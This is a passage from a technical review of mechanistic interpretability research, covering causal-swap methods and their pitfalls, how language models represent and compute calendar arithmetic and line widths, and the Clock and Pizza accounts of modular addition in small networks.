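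A final edit changed only some of the information that attention retrieves when the models recall Alice's name. The models then named Daisy as Beth's mother but still named Beth as Alice's daughter. No consistent family tree gives both answers, so the answers must depend on partly separate stored associations.

Swapping whole vectors involved no fitting to the resulting answers, so overfitting can't explain why the swaps worked. But replacing a vector in every layer doesn't show which directions or layers carry the role.

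### When the map does the computing

DAS normally uses a linear map, but a model might encode information nonlinearly. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if the map can be any invertible function, any algorithm for a task can be matched perfectly to any network that solves it. They made five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as all finite texts are.
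- Different inputs give different activations in every layer.
- In every layer, each possible output has some activation that produces it.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to match the steps of the algorithm.
- The network solves the task.

A flexible enough map can identify which inputs went into a swap, because every input has its own activation. It can then output an activation that makes the network give the algorithm's answer, since every output has an activation that produces it. The map computes the answer, so the network needs no intermediate step that resembles the algorithm's.

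Sutter and colleagues found that such maps can also be learned in practice. Their first task gives a small network two pairs of vectors, and the correct answer is yes if the vectors are equal in both pairs or in neither. Swapping the results of the two comparisons with linear maps worked much less well in the third layer than in earlier ones, while nonlinear maps worked almost perfectly in every layer. In untrained networks, the most complex map reached an IIA above 80% on this yes-or-no task.

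The second task was to complete a sentence in which one of two people gives something to the other, so if John gives Mary a bottle of milk, the right completion is "Mary". Nonlinear maps reached an IIA of 100% in randomly initialised language models from the Pythia family. They also matched the algorithm to the two smallest trained models, which never learn the task. A match is therefore possible even when the fifth assumption is false.

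The theorem guarantees that a map exists, but not that anyone can learn it from limited data or that it will work on new inputs. When Sutter and colleagues tested the second task on names absent from training, the nonlinear map failed. The equivalent test for the calendar is to leave whole months out of the search for R, then test R on those months.

Researchers should also run the same search on an untrained network. The theorem does not apply to linear maps, and in the largest Pythia model tested, the IIA of linear maps roughly followed the model's progress on the task. But their IIA was sometimes higher than the model's accuracy, which suggests that even a linear map can learn part of the task itself.

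### Dormant pathways

A linear swap along a single direction can still create the effect it is supposed to detect. Makelov and colleagues give the example of a network that copies a number x to its output y through three hidden units:

h = (x, 0, x),  y = 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃

The third unit carries x to the output. The first also holds x but has no effect on the output, and the second could affect the output but is always zero. For x = 1 the hidden vector is (1, 0, 1), and for x = 5 it is (5, 0, 5). Suppose we replace the component of the x = 1 vector along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 with that of the x = 5 vector. The difference between the runs along this direction comes entirely from the first unit, but the swap divides it between the first two units. The new hidden vector is (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2·2 + 1 = 5.

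We would expect the same result if the direction carried x to the output, but its two units contribute nothing to the output in a normal run. The swap used a variation that otherwise has no effect on the output to activate a normally dormant pathway.

Makelov and colleagues looked for the same effect in GPT-2 Small, on a task where the model chooses between two names. They used DAS to find a direction that encodes which name comes first. They searched layer 8 in both the hidden activations of the feed-forward block and the residual stream, which is the running total to which each layer adds its results. They then removed the part of each direction that doesn't affect the next matrix's output and repeated the swap. In the feed-forward block, that matrix reduces 3,072 numbers to 768, so at least three-quarters of the dimensions don't affect its output.

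In this table, 0% in the middle column means the swap didn't change the model's preference for the correct name, and 100% means it removed the preference on average.

| What the researchers swapped | Reduction in preference | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Whole feed-forward activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Learned direction, ignored part removed | 13.5% | 0.2% |
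| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Learned direction, ignored part removed | 127.5% | 63.1% |

After the removal, the effect remains in the residual stream but mostly disappears in the feed-forward block. Swapping one direction within the feed-forward activation greatly weakened the correct answer, which is suspicious because swapping the whole activation slightly strengthened that answer.

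Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion" because they consider an IIA of about 4% a failure to find the variable, so the result never looked like a success. They also note that the preference measure can reach 50% without changing any answers, for example if the probability of the correct name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025. Makelov and colleagues had argued that such partial effects matter because models often spread a signal over several components, and three components with effects of this size would together change the answer.

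Wu and colleagues also object to the check itself. Natural activations vary in directions that later layers ignore, so a direction that faithfully carries a variable may also have an ignored part. They calculate that even the third unit of the toy network fails the check. Removing the ignored part of (0, 0, 1) leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), and swapping along that vector gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5.

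But this calculation uses the remaining vector at its reduced length, while the swap formula requires a direction of length 1. With the vector rescaled to length 1, the output is 5 and the third unit passes, but so does the misleading direction (1, 1, 0)/√2. The output of this network depends on only one direction in the hidden space, so removing the part of any other direction that the output ignores leaves a vector along that one. The toy network is therefore too simple to show whether the check works. Makelov and colleagues also call the network's distinction between faithful and misleading directions artificial, because a different choice of axes exchanges their roles. The GPT-2 results are better evidence because the check separates the two locations there.

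Wu and colleagues agree with Makelov and colleagues about those locations. In their own experiments, they also found an IIA of about 4% in the feed-forward block and 70% in the residual stream. They criticise a separate experiment on factual recall, in which Makelov and colleagues learned each direction from one pair of facts and tested it on the same pair.

### Activations that never occur naturally

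A swap can combine parts that never occur together. On the calendar circle, December is at (1, 0) and March is at (0, 1). Taking the first coordinate from December and the second from March gives (1, 1), which is off the circle, 1.41 from the centre. Swapping both coordinates together avoids this. Grant and colleagues proved that exchanging individual coordinates will eventually produce a point outside any shape except a box aligned with the axes. They also found that three common methods shift activations away from their natural distribution: adding the average difference between two groups, replacing activations with sparse-autoencoder reconstructions, and a version of DAS.

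Whether the change matters depends on the claim. It does not undermine a claim about which directions affect the output if later layers ignore it, or if they respond only to the sign of a coordinate and that sign stays the same.

An intervention can produce the intended output through a unit that the model never uses on natural inputs. Grant and colleagues construct a small circuit in which this happens. The circuit adds up the outputs of three ReLU units and assigns an input to class A if the total is positive, and to class B otherwise. One unit responds to some inputs in class A, another responds to the rest, and the third never responds to a natural input. Adding the average difference between the classes to one of the class B activations turns on only the third unit, which raises the total from 0 to 0.5 and changes the classification to A.

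The damage can also appear in only some contexts. When Grant and colleagues added a context input to the circuit, the same altered activation gave class A in some contexts and an unrelated third class in others, so a researcher who tested only the contexts that gave class A would miss the damage.

Their remedy is to train the map to produce natural-looking activations. Suppose a swap should turn "two months after April" into "two months after October". The researcher collects natural activations from prompts that really ask for two months after October, averages them to get h̄, and adds a penalty to the DAS loss:

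½‖ĥ − h̄‖² − ½(ĥ · h̄)/(‖ĥ‖‖h̄‖)

The first term penalises distance from the natural average, and the second rewards pointing in the same direction. In a 7-billion-parameter language model, giving this penalty a small weight brought the swapped activations closer to the natural distribution without lowering IIA.

Grant and colleagues also tried a version that applies only to the subspaces being swapped and replaces the usual DAS loss. On synthetic data, it reduced the distance between the swapped and natural distributions from 0.032 to 0.007, while IIA stayed above 99%. The learned maps also worked better on groups of classes left out of training. Grant and colleagues caution that a smaller distance makes hidden pathways less likely but doesn't rule them out.

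### The layer with the clearest geometry

A structure can be easiest to see in a layer where changing it has little effect. In *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States*, Cacioli (2026) studied how six language models represent numbers around 10 and 100, where the number of digits changes. In the middle layers of every model, numbers on opposite sides of such a boundary were further apart than their sizes alone would predict.

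In one of the models, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Cacioli fitted a direction that separates numbers below 10 from the rest and pushed activations along it while the model judged which of two numbers was larger. The push changed the model's confidence by 0.621 in layer 5, where the geometry was still forming. The change was only 0.018 in layer 16, where the geometry was much clearer, and 0.058 in layer 23, where it was near its clearest. The push also raised confidence in layer 5 but lowered it in layer 8.

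Tiblias and colleagues likewise found that noise had less effect in later layers. They suggest that information about the date has spread to other tokens by then, and that the model can rebuild it from them. If so, a circle at the date token could still be clear in a late layer even though the model no longer needs it there.

The pushes in Cacioli's experiment may have been smaller in later layers, which could account for part of the drop. The size of the fitted probe's weights determined the length of each push, and those weights tend to be smaller where the two groups are further apart. Smaller pushes would also help to explain why random pushes of the same length had less effect in later layers. The probe's push had about 70 times the effect of a random push in layer 5 and 11 times in layer 16, a much smaller drop than the raw figures suggest. A fairer test would move the activations by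 the same fraction of the distance between the two groups in every layer.

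## Do language models calculate with the circles and curves in their activations?

Llama-3.1-8B has a circle of months in its activations, but it adds months as ordinary numbers rather than by moving around the circle. To find the month six months after August, it treats August as 8, adds 6 to get 14, and converts 14 to February. The circle matters when the model reads the starting month and when it picks the answer. In a different task, deciding where to break a line of text, Claude 3.5 Haiku does seem to calculate by rotating one curve against another.

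### Writing a different day onto the circle

After finding circles of weekdays and months, *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* tested whether models use them to answer questions such as "Two days from Monday is" and "Four months from January is". Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 weekday questions and 125 of 144 month questions correctly, and Llama 3 8B answered 29 and 143. GPT-2 also has both circles but answered only 8 and 10, about what guessing would give, so having the circles is not enough to do the arithmetic.

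The researchers then intervened on the token that names the starting day. They fitted a probe for the circle in the top five principal components, moved the activation to another day's position on the circle, and replaced the rest of the activation with its average over all the prompts. If the model gets the starting day from the circle, changing Monday to Thursday in "Two days from Monday" should change the answer from Wednesday to Saturday. In early layers, the intervention shifted the models' scores towards the new answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation with one from a prompt that contained the new day. The effect faded at around layers 15 to 17, where the models copy the starting day to the final token.

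The researchers also set activations to points that don't correspond to any weekday, at angles all around the circle and at distances from its center ranging from zero to twice its radius. Mistral 7B's answers indicated that it uses the angle to determine the day.

These experiments show that later layers use the circle to identify the starting day, but not that the model adds by rotating rather than by looking up the answer in a memorised table. The interventions therefore don't fully support the paper's description of the circles as "the fundamental unit of computation in these tasks".

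### August plus six is fourteen

*Arithmetic in the Wild* examined addition in Llama-3.1-8B, using questions such as "What month is six months after August?" and equivalents for weekdays and 24-hour times. When the number to add was at most one full cycle, the model was 82% accurate on months, 92% on weekdays and 97% on hours.

The model's errors were a first clue that it might not add months by rotation. If January is 1, the sum for "three months after June" is 9. The model was always right when the sum was 12 or less, but when the sum was larger and the answer fell in a new year, its accuracy was only 55% (with up to 24 months to add). A rotation would treat "four months after January" and "four months after November" the same way, so it doesn't explain this gap. This evidence is weak, though, because the closely related Llama 3 8B had correctly answered 143 of 144 month questions in a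 test that used different wording and counted only month names as possible answers.

To find where the addition happens, the researchers used distributed alignment search at the last token of the question to look for separate subspaces that hold the starting month, the number of months to add and the answer. Just before the feed-forward block of layer 18, swapping the starting month between two questions produced the predicted answer in 93% of test pairs, and swapping the number to add did so in 98%. Just after that block, swapping the starting month succeeded about 80 percentage points less often, while swapping the answer worked in 85% of pairs. So this block seems to combine the two inputs. Weekdays and hours gave the same pattern. The answer to plain sums such as "6+8=" also appeared at layer 18, although the two numbers were harder to separate beforehand (62% and 64%).

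The researchers also looked for circles and found the month circle throughout the model at the token that names the month. But at the final token, they couldn't reliably find a circle of answers until layers 22 to 25, well after the answer had begun to appear.

Failing to find a circle is weak evidence that the model has none, though, because the probes searched only the top five principal components and a circle could lie outside them. This had happened in Mistral 7B, where the circle of answers became visible only after researchers subtracted the parts of the activations that the starting day and the number of days could each explain separately.

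### Swapping sums and months

Moving activations between month questions and plain sums gives better evidence. On a calendar circle, totals of 3 and 15 are the same point, March. If the model does ordinary addition, its activations at layer 18 should still represent them as different numbers.

The researchers joined the answer subspaces for months and for addition, and copied that part of the activation from a month question into a prompt such as "2+5=". After a swap from "six months after August", the model should output 14 (8 + 6). Over 60% of swaps produced the predicted sum, counting outputs that were exactly 100 too high, such as 114. Questions with sums of 3 and 15 produced different numbers, even though the answer to both is March. The swap never made the name of a month more likely.

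Sums of months never reach 100, so the model may not represent the hundreds digit when it answers these questions. This could explain the outputs that were 100 too high.

The same swap shows that when the model got a month question wrong, it had often added correctly and then failed to convert the sum to a month. For wrongly answered questions such as "twenty months after October", the swap still produced the correct sum (here 30) in 63% of cases.

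Swaps in the other direction also worked. Copying from "6+8=" into any month question should produce February, and at layer 18 such swaps gave the predicted month about as often as the model normally answers month questions correctly. The success rate was at least 40% for all three calendar tasks. The model answered with the month, not the number 14.

Overfitting by the alignment search can't easily explain these results, because the researchers searched for each subspace on one task at a time. No search selected a subspace for its ability to turn a sum into a month or a month into a sum.

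The weekday results are less clear because nobody knows which number the model gives to each day. The swaps fit best with Monday as 5, but another experiment, described below, worked best with Saturday as 0 and Monday as 2. The researchers chose these numberings after seeing the results and say they can't explain them well. The match is still some evidence, because a single numbering has to work for all seven days, but it is weaker than the evidence for months and hours, where convention fixes the numbering.

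### Circles for numbers

The sums at layer 18 lie on circles that represent numbers rather than months. For each period T from 1 to 150, the researchers fitted a probe for the sine and cosine of 2πn/T, where n is the answer to an ordinary addition problem. The probes worked well for periods 2, 5, 10 and 20, and the signal was strong but less sharply defined for longer periods such as 50 and 100. The researchers also found circles with periods 2, 5 and 10 when they applied the same probes to questions about months, weekdays and hours.

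The table gives the angle of three sums on circles with different periods.

| Sum | Period 2 | Period 5 | Period 10 | Period 20 | Period 12 (calendar) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 144° | 72° | 36° | 60° |
| 4 | 0° | 288° | 144° | 72° | 120° |
| 14 | 0° | 288° | 144° | 252° | 60° |

On the calendar circle, 14 and 2 are at the same point, because both mean February. Circles with periods 2, 5 and 10 together separate 14 from 2, but not from 4, which has the same last digit. To separate 14 from 4, the model needs a longer period, such as 20. Short periods are useful because they separate neighbouring numbers clearly. On a circle with period 100, 13 and 14 are only 3.6° apart, but with period 2 they are on opposite sides.

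To test whether the model uses these features, the researchers changed the angles. The sum for "four months after March" is 7, so setting every circle to the angle for 6 should change the answer from July to June. This worked on average over many questions about months, weekdays and hours, even though the researchers had trained the probes only on plain sums.

However, the researchers had to enlarge each circle's radius to ten times its normal size, and changes this large may work through pathways that are normally dormant. Results also varied by question. Steering mostly worked for "seven months after January" but largely failed for "three months after January". The researchers conclude that these features alone may not fully override what later layers compute. The swaps between sums and months are stronger evidence because they needed no such amplification.

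### Twenty-eight neurons

The researchers then looked for the neurons that do the addition. Each neuron in a feed-forward block adds a fixed vector to the activation, scaled by how strongly the neuron responds. In layer 18, 28 neurons (about 0.2% of the total) have vectors that lie largely within the answer subspace for plain sums, based on a cutoff the researchers chose by eye. Nearly all the neurons that met the same cutoff for months, weekdays or hours were among these 28.

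They tested the group by setting the 28 neurons to zero, and then by setting all the other neurons in the layer to zero. The accuracies without ablation differ slightly from those given earlier.

| Task | No ablation | 28 neurons set to zero | All others in the layer set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Months (adding up to 12) | 81% | 37% | 78% |
| Weekdays (adding up to 7) | 92% | 41% | 90% |
| Hours (adding up to 24) | 93% | 51% | 81% |
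| Plain sums (numbers up to 100) | 95% | 24% | 86% |

The 28 neurons account for most of the layer's contribution to these tasks, but they aren't the whole mechanism. Without them, the model is still 37% accurate on months, compared with 8% for guessing. The researchers suspect that they missed some neurons with long periods, because keeping only the 28 caused errors mostly in sums of two large numbers.

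The researchers also examined when each neuron responds, to learn what it computes. They could sort the neurons into groups with periods 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. One neuron with period 10 responds similarly to "seven hours after 06:00", "seven months after June" and "seventeen hours after 16:00", which all add a number ending in 7 to a number ending in 6 (June is month 6).

Each neuron multiplies two readings of the activation. In one neuron with period 5, one reading responds when the starting hour is a multiple of five, and the other responds when the number of hours to add leaves a remainder of 1 after division by five. The product is large only when both are true, and then the sum of the two numbers also leaves a remainder of 1. The vectors of the neurons in each group add up to an arrow that points to the correct angle on the circle with that group's period. For "four hours after 18:00",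 the sum is 22, and the arrow on the circle with period 5 points to 2.

Two of the neurons have period 2 and separate odd sums from even ones. If that is their role, removing them should make the model confuse each answer with its neighbours. When the researchers set only these two neurons to zero, probability moved from the correct answer to neighbouring answers with the wrong parity. This shift is more informative than the overall drop in accuracy because it matches a prediction about which errors would appear.

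The researchers did not work out how later layers convert 14 to February. They also studied only one model and only questions about moving forward in time, so the model might handle "four months before July" differently.

### Steering along a curve

In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) studied the same model and reached a seemingly opposite conclusion. They argue that the shape of the activations, including the circles of weekdays and months, controls the model's behaviour.

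They asked similar questions about weekdays, months, letters of the alphabet and people's ages. At layer 28 of the model's 32, they averaged the final token's activations over all questions with the same correct answer. This gave one point for each answer, in a space they reduced to 64 dimensions. They fitted a smooth curve through the points, closed for weekdays and months and open for letters and ages.

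They fitted a second curve to the model's outputs. For the weekdays, each output is a list of eight probabilities, one for each day and one for all other tokens. The distance between two outputs p and q is

d(p, q) = ‖√p − √q‖ / √2

which is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they have no overlap. These outputs form a loop too, because the model gives most of the probability to one day and most of the rest to the days next to it.

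Wurgaft and colleagues found that distances along the activation curve correlated with distances along the output curve at 0.99 for weekdays and 0.89 for months. When they used straight-line distances between activations instead, the correlations fell to 0.89 and 0.53. For letters and ages, the correlations were both 0.999 along the curves, compared with 0.71 and 0.36 for straight lines.

The correlations for letters and ages are weaker evidence than they look, because the researchers joined the points in their known order. Suppose the 91 ages had unrelated activations, all equally far apart. Every step along the curve would be about the same length, so ages 20 and 40 would be about twice as far apart along the curve as ages 20 and 30. If the steps along the output curve were also about equal, the two sets of distances would correlate almost perfectly, even though the activations had no meaningful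 shape. The correlations for weekdays and months are better evidence, because the researchers took the order of those points from the activations.

The researchers then tried to move the answer from Monday to Thursday by replacing the final token's activation with each of 50 points along the curve between the two days, and recorded the outputs. They did the same with 50 points along a straight line. Along the curve, the most likely answer moved from Monday to Tuesday, Wednesday and Thursday. Along the straight line, probability jumped between days that aren't neighbours, and unrelated tokens sometimes became more likely than any day.

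They measured how far these outputs strayed from the output curve, adding up the deviations over the whole path.

| Task | Steering along the curve | Steering in a straight line |
|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Months | 0.36 | 1.09 |
| Letters | 2.42 | 6.95 |
| Ages | 5.21 | 13.49 |

Steering along the curve clearly gives more natural outputs than straight-line steering, but part of this result was almost guaranteed. The curve from Monday to Thursday passes exactly through the average activations for Tuesday and Wednesday, so we would expect the model to name those days along the way even if their activations were scattered at random. A path of straight segments through the same points would be a fairer comparison. The comparison is also uneven because steering along the curve changed only the 64 dimensions that contain it, while straight-line steering replaced the whole activation.

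A reverse experiment avoids the first problem. The researchers started with a straight path between two answers and adjusted it until the model's outputs followed the output curve. The optimisation did not use the average activations for the answers in between, but the path still bent towards the activation curve. On a measure where 1 is a perfect match, the adjusted path for weekdays scored 0.77 and the straight line scored 0.42. The scores were 0.75 and 0.32 for months, 0.78 and 0.23 for letters, and 0.47 and 0.24 for ages. For every task except weekdays, the researchers also added a small penalty that kept the activations close to a typical length. This penalty could itself push a path outwards from the middle of a circle, so the weekday result is the least ambiguous.

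They found similar effects with shapes that the model could not have learned in training. They assigned arbitrary words to the points of a 5 × 5 grid and gave the model a long list of words produced by a random walk between neighbouring points. The model's activations came to form a curved surface that matched the grid. Steering along one direction of this surface moved the predicted position up or down the grid with little sideways movement.

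### Before and after the addition

The two sets of results are compatible, and several researchers worked on both papers. They concern different stages of the same calculation.

| Where | What the activations hold | Evidence of use |
|---|---|---|
| Starting month's token, early layers | Circle of months | Writing in another month changes the answer (in Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B) |
| Final token, layer 18 | Ordinary sum, on circles with periods such as 2, 5 and 10 | Swaps between month questions and plain sums |
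| Final token, layer 28 | Circle of answers | Steering along the circle changes the answer |

Wurgaft and colleagues chose a late layer so that the shapes would be fully formed. By layer 28, the model has added 6 to 8 and converted 14 to February. Moving the activation around the circle at that point changes which month the model outputs, but not the addition. The researchers acknowledge that all their experiments manipulate the model's outputs directly, not the intermediate steps.

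The model uses its month circle to choose which month to name but, as far as the evidence shows, not to add. The circle could return in the late layers simply because the model is choosing among words whose vectors already reflect the calendar through the statistics of text.

### Counting the characters in a line

Language models can also calculate with curves. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku decides when to start a new line in text with a fixed maximum line width. The model receives tokens without their lengths, so it has to work out how many characters the current line contains, how wide the lines are and whether the next word will fit.

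The model represents the number of characters in the line so far along a twisting curve. The researchers found this curve by averaging the activations for each count from 1 to 150, and six dimensions captured 95% of the variation in the averages. A linear probe can predict the count with an R² of 0.985, even though the model doesn't store it along a single direction. The model represents the widths of earlier lines on a similar curve at the tokens that mark line breaks.

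The model detects the end of a line by comparing a position on one curve with a position on the other. It does this with attention heads, the parts of an attention block that determine which earlier tokens to draw information from. Each head multiplies the current token's activation by one matrix and an earlier token's activation by another, then takes the dot product of the results. A larger dot product means more attention to that earlier token.

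A simplified version with circles shows how this can measure the space left. Suppose a count of i characters has an angle of iφ, and a line width of k characters has an angle of kφ. If the head rotates the count forwards by εφ, the dot product is

cos((k − i − ε)φ)

This is largest when k − i = ε, that is, when exactly ε characters remain, whatever the line width. Storing the count and the width as single numbers wouldn't work, because their product would grow with both and never peak near the end of the line.

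Gurnee and colleagues found this kind of rotation in the model's weights. They fitted probe vectors for every count and every width and compared them before and after applying a head's matrices. Before the matrices were applied, each count was most similar to the equal width, with a cosine similarity of only about 0.25. Afterwards, each count aligned almost perfectly with a slightly larger width. A randomly chosen head in the same layer produced almost no such pattern.

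The model has several of these heads, each with a different offset. A single head gives similar outputs when 5 and 17 characters remain, but the heads' combined output distinguishes the two cases. In real text, each head's attention peaked at a different distance from the end of the line, as expected from the weights.

Near the end of the model, the number of characters remaining and the length of the next word vary along nearly perpendicular directions. A flat boundary can therefore separate the cases where the word fits from those where it doesn't. On real text, a boundary fitted to the average activations gave a higher score to a place where the line should break than to one where it shouldn't 91% of the time.

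Several experiments support the claim that the model uses these counts. Removing the six-dimensional subspace made predictions much worse when the next token was a line break, but had little effect otherwise. In another test, a line had 42 characters, and adding the next word, "aluminum", would exceed the 50-character limit. Replacing only the part of the activations that represents 42 with the average for another count changed whether the model broke the line.

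The researchers also disrupted the model's prediction by changing only the text, so objections about unnatural activations don't apply in the same way. Some of the counting heads also attend to "@@", which marks the start of a section in files that list changes to computer code. Inserting "@@" into the aluminum example, without changing the line's length, drew the heads' attention away from the previous line break and disrupted the prediction. The researchers then tried 180 pairs of characters. Most had a moderate effect, but a few, mainly ones common in code, disrupted the prediction strongly. Pairs that drew more attention away from the line break tended to change the prediction more.

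The evidence for the rotation itself is less direct because the interventions changed the counts but not the rotation. It comes from the weights and from the match between predicted and observed attention. A direct test would be to edit the heads' matrices so that each head responds ten characters earlier, then check whether the model breaks lines about ten characters earlier.

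## What shape do networks trained on modular addition learn?

Small networks trained to add two numbers modulo n usually place each number on several circles at once. Researchers have disagreed about how the network then combines its two inputs. In 2023 they described two methods, the Clock and the Pizza, which arrange the pairs of numbers in different shapes. They later measured both kinds of network and found the Pizza's shape, a filled disc, in each, including in the published model that had served as the example of a Clock.

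### Addition with waves

The task is to output a + b modulo n. For n = 59, 40 + 30 gives 11. If the numbers are spaced evenly round a circle, as the months were, with 0 at 0°, then 40 is at 244° and 30 is at 183°. These angles add up to 427°, which is a full turn plus 67°, the position of 11.

The network also has to give every possible answer c a score. A wave does this:

cos(w(a + b − c)),  w = 2πk/n

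Here k, the frequency, is the number of times the sequence 0 to n − 1 goes round the circle. The correct answer scores 1, but with k = 1 the answer 12 scores 0.994, which is too close to be reliable. A higher frequency has the same problem with different answers. With k = 17, for example, 4 and 18 score 0.994. Combining several frequencies solves this, much as Llama-3.1-8B combines several periods. If we add the scores for k = 3, 17 and 44 (the frequencies in one of the trained networks described below), the correct answer scores 3 and no wrong answer scores more than 1.94.

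### The Clock

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the pairs for n = 113. It soon memorised those pairs but could answer the others only after about 10,000 passes through the data, a delay known as grokking. Its embeddings then contained waves of six frequencies, five of which mattered in later parts of the network.

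Adding two angles requires multiplication, because

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

Nanda and colleagues concluded that the attention and feed-forward blocks together compute these products, and that the last matrices turn the result into scores. The formula for the scores explained 95% of the variance in the network's outputs. Deleting any of the five frequencies from the outputs greatly increased the loss, while deleting everything else reduced it by 70%. They also identified ten directions in the feed-forward activations, a sine and a cosine for each frequency. Keeping only those directions halved the loss, and removing them made the network worse than uniform guessing.

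These interventions show that the network uses waves in a + b by the end of the feed-forward block, but not how it produces them, since any method that produced the same waves would pass the same tests.

### The Pizza

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) compared two one-layer transformers trained on addition modulo 59. One had ordinary trainable attention, and the other had constant attention, which gives every token the same weight and so can't multiply one input by the other. Both solved the task and learned circular embeddings.

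*The Clock and the Pizza* calls the angle-adding method the Clock and argues that it relies on attention to multiply the inputs' coordinates. The network with constant attention seemed to average the two points instead. On a twelve-hour clock, 8 is at 240° and 6 is at 180°, so their midpoint is at 210°, 0.87 of the circle's radius from the centre. The midpoint for 7 + 7 is also at 210°, and the midpoint for 1 + 1 is directly opposite, at 30°. All three sums equal 2 modulo 12, and their midpoints lie on one line through the centre. Doubling either angle gives 60°, the position of 2. Each answer has its own line, and the regions around these lines divide the disc like slices of pizza.

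A network can double an angle without multiplying, because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t, and two ReLU neurons can compute an absolute value. The resulting score is

|cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c))

The first factor is the midpoint's distance from the centre. It is zero for opposite numbers on the clock, such as 1 and 7 or 2 and 8. These pairs have different sums but the same midpoint, so the network needs other frequencies to tell them apart.

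Zhong and colleagues proposed two metrics to identify which method a network uses. Distance irrelevance compares how much the correct answer's score varies among pairs with the same a − b with how much it varies among all pairs. A low value means that the score depends heavily on a − b, as expected for the Pizza method. The value was 0.17 with constant attention and 0.85 with trainable attention. Gradient symmetricity measures how similarly small changes to the two embeddings affect an output. It was 99% with constant attention and 33% with trainable attention.

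They also reduced the embeddings of the constant-attention network to a single circle. The Pizza formula then explained 99% of the variance in its outputs, compared with 75% for the Clock formula. This is good evidence for the Pizza in that network. The evidence for the Clock in the other network was less direct, because both metrics describe how outputs respond to inputs rather than the shape that the pairs form inside the network.

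### An approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem

In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) proposed that all these networks follow a single, more abstract procedure. The Chinese Remainder Theorem lets us identify a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and a remainder of 10 when divided by 13. This works because 91 is 7 × 13, whereas 59 is prime and can't be split this way.

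A wave can sort numbers into approximate groups even when n is prime. For n = 66, a wave of frequency 11 has the same value at 0, 6, 12 and 18. For n = 67, which is prime, its values at those numbers are 1, 0.996, 0.982 and 0.961, so a neuron that follows the wave responds almost equally to all four. McCracken and colleagues call such a group an approximate coset. Each frequency narrows the answer down to a different group, and the correct answer is the number that best fits all of them.

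A network needs few frequencies. According to their theorem, when n = 59, five random frequencies give at least a 90% chance that the correct answer outscores every other answer by at least a tenth of its own score. When n = 5,900, nine frequencies give the same guarantee. In trained networks, the number of frequencies also grew roughly with the logarithm of n.

The researchers tested networks with one to four layers, with and without attention. In the first layer, nearly every neuron's input was close to a wave in a plus a wave in b. Replacing these inputs with the fitted waves left accuracy unchanged in most of the training settings, even with trainable attention. This is stronger evidence than a good fit because it shows that accuracy in those settings doesn't depend on what the waves leave out.

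But the abstract procedure doesn't specify how a network combines a and b. McCracken and colleagues say that Clock and Pizza circuits could both implement it, so we can't tell from their account alone whether the two kinds of network differ.

### Discs and tori

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, worked out which shapes such neurons can form. They group all the neurons with the same frequency and look at their pre-activations, the weighted sums that enter the ReLU. A simple neuron has the pre-activation

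cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + ψ)

where the phases φ and ψ set where each wave peaks. Expanding the cosines gives

cos φ cos(wa) − sin φ sin(wa) + cos ψ cos(wb) − sin ψ sin(wb)

The pre-activation of every neuron in the group is therefore a weighted sum of sin(wa), cos(wa), sin(wb) and cos(wb), so the group's pre-activations vary in at most four dimensions, however many neurons it contains. The first two terms give a point on a circle for a, and the last two give a point on a circle for b, so the pairs (a, b) lie on a torus.

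If φ = ψ in every neuron, the four quantities combine into two:

cos(wa) + cos(wb),  sin(wa) + sin(wb)

These are the coordinates of the sum of two points on a circle, which is twice their midpoint. The pairs now fill a disc, as in the Pizza algorithm. By the theorem, matched phases almost surely give this two-dimensional disc, and independent phases almost surely give a four-dimensional torus.

Real networks can fall between these cases. If each neuron's phases differ by about 11°, in either direction at random, the disc's plane still accounts for 99% of the variance. If the phases are unrelated, the plane accounts for only half, and each of the four dimensions accounts for an equal share.

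A Clock would put all pairs with the same sum at the same point on a ring. Simple neurons can't do this, because their pre-activations contain no products of waves in a and b. Because the theorem assumes simple neurons, it rules out the Clock by assumption, and the case against the Clock depends on measurements of real neurons.

### Measuring the published Clock

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues downloaded the two models that Zhong and colleagues published as examples of a Clock and a Pizza. They also trained two networks without attention, one that receives the sum of the two embeddings and one that receives them concatenated. For one frequency group in each network, they applied PCA to the pre-activations for all 3,481 input pairs.

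| Network | Variance explained | Shape |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of embeddings | Over 99% by two components | Disc |
| Constant attention (published Pizza) | Over 99% by two components | Disc |
| Trainable attention (published Clock) | Over 99% by two components | Disc |
| Embeddings end to end | About 25% by each of four components | Torus |

The plots distinguish a Clock from a Pizza, but the percentages alone would not, because a ring lies in a plane just as a disc does. In a Clock, the 3,481 pairs would occupy only 59 points around a ring, but in the published Clock model they fill a disc that looks almost identical to the Pizza model's. This result doesn't depend on assuming that the neurons are simple.

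In the first network, the architecture imposes the disc. A neuron that receives only the sum of two embeddings must respond to a and b in the same way, so its phases for the two inputs match regardless of what it learns. Trainable attention constrains the network less, so finding the disc there is more informative.

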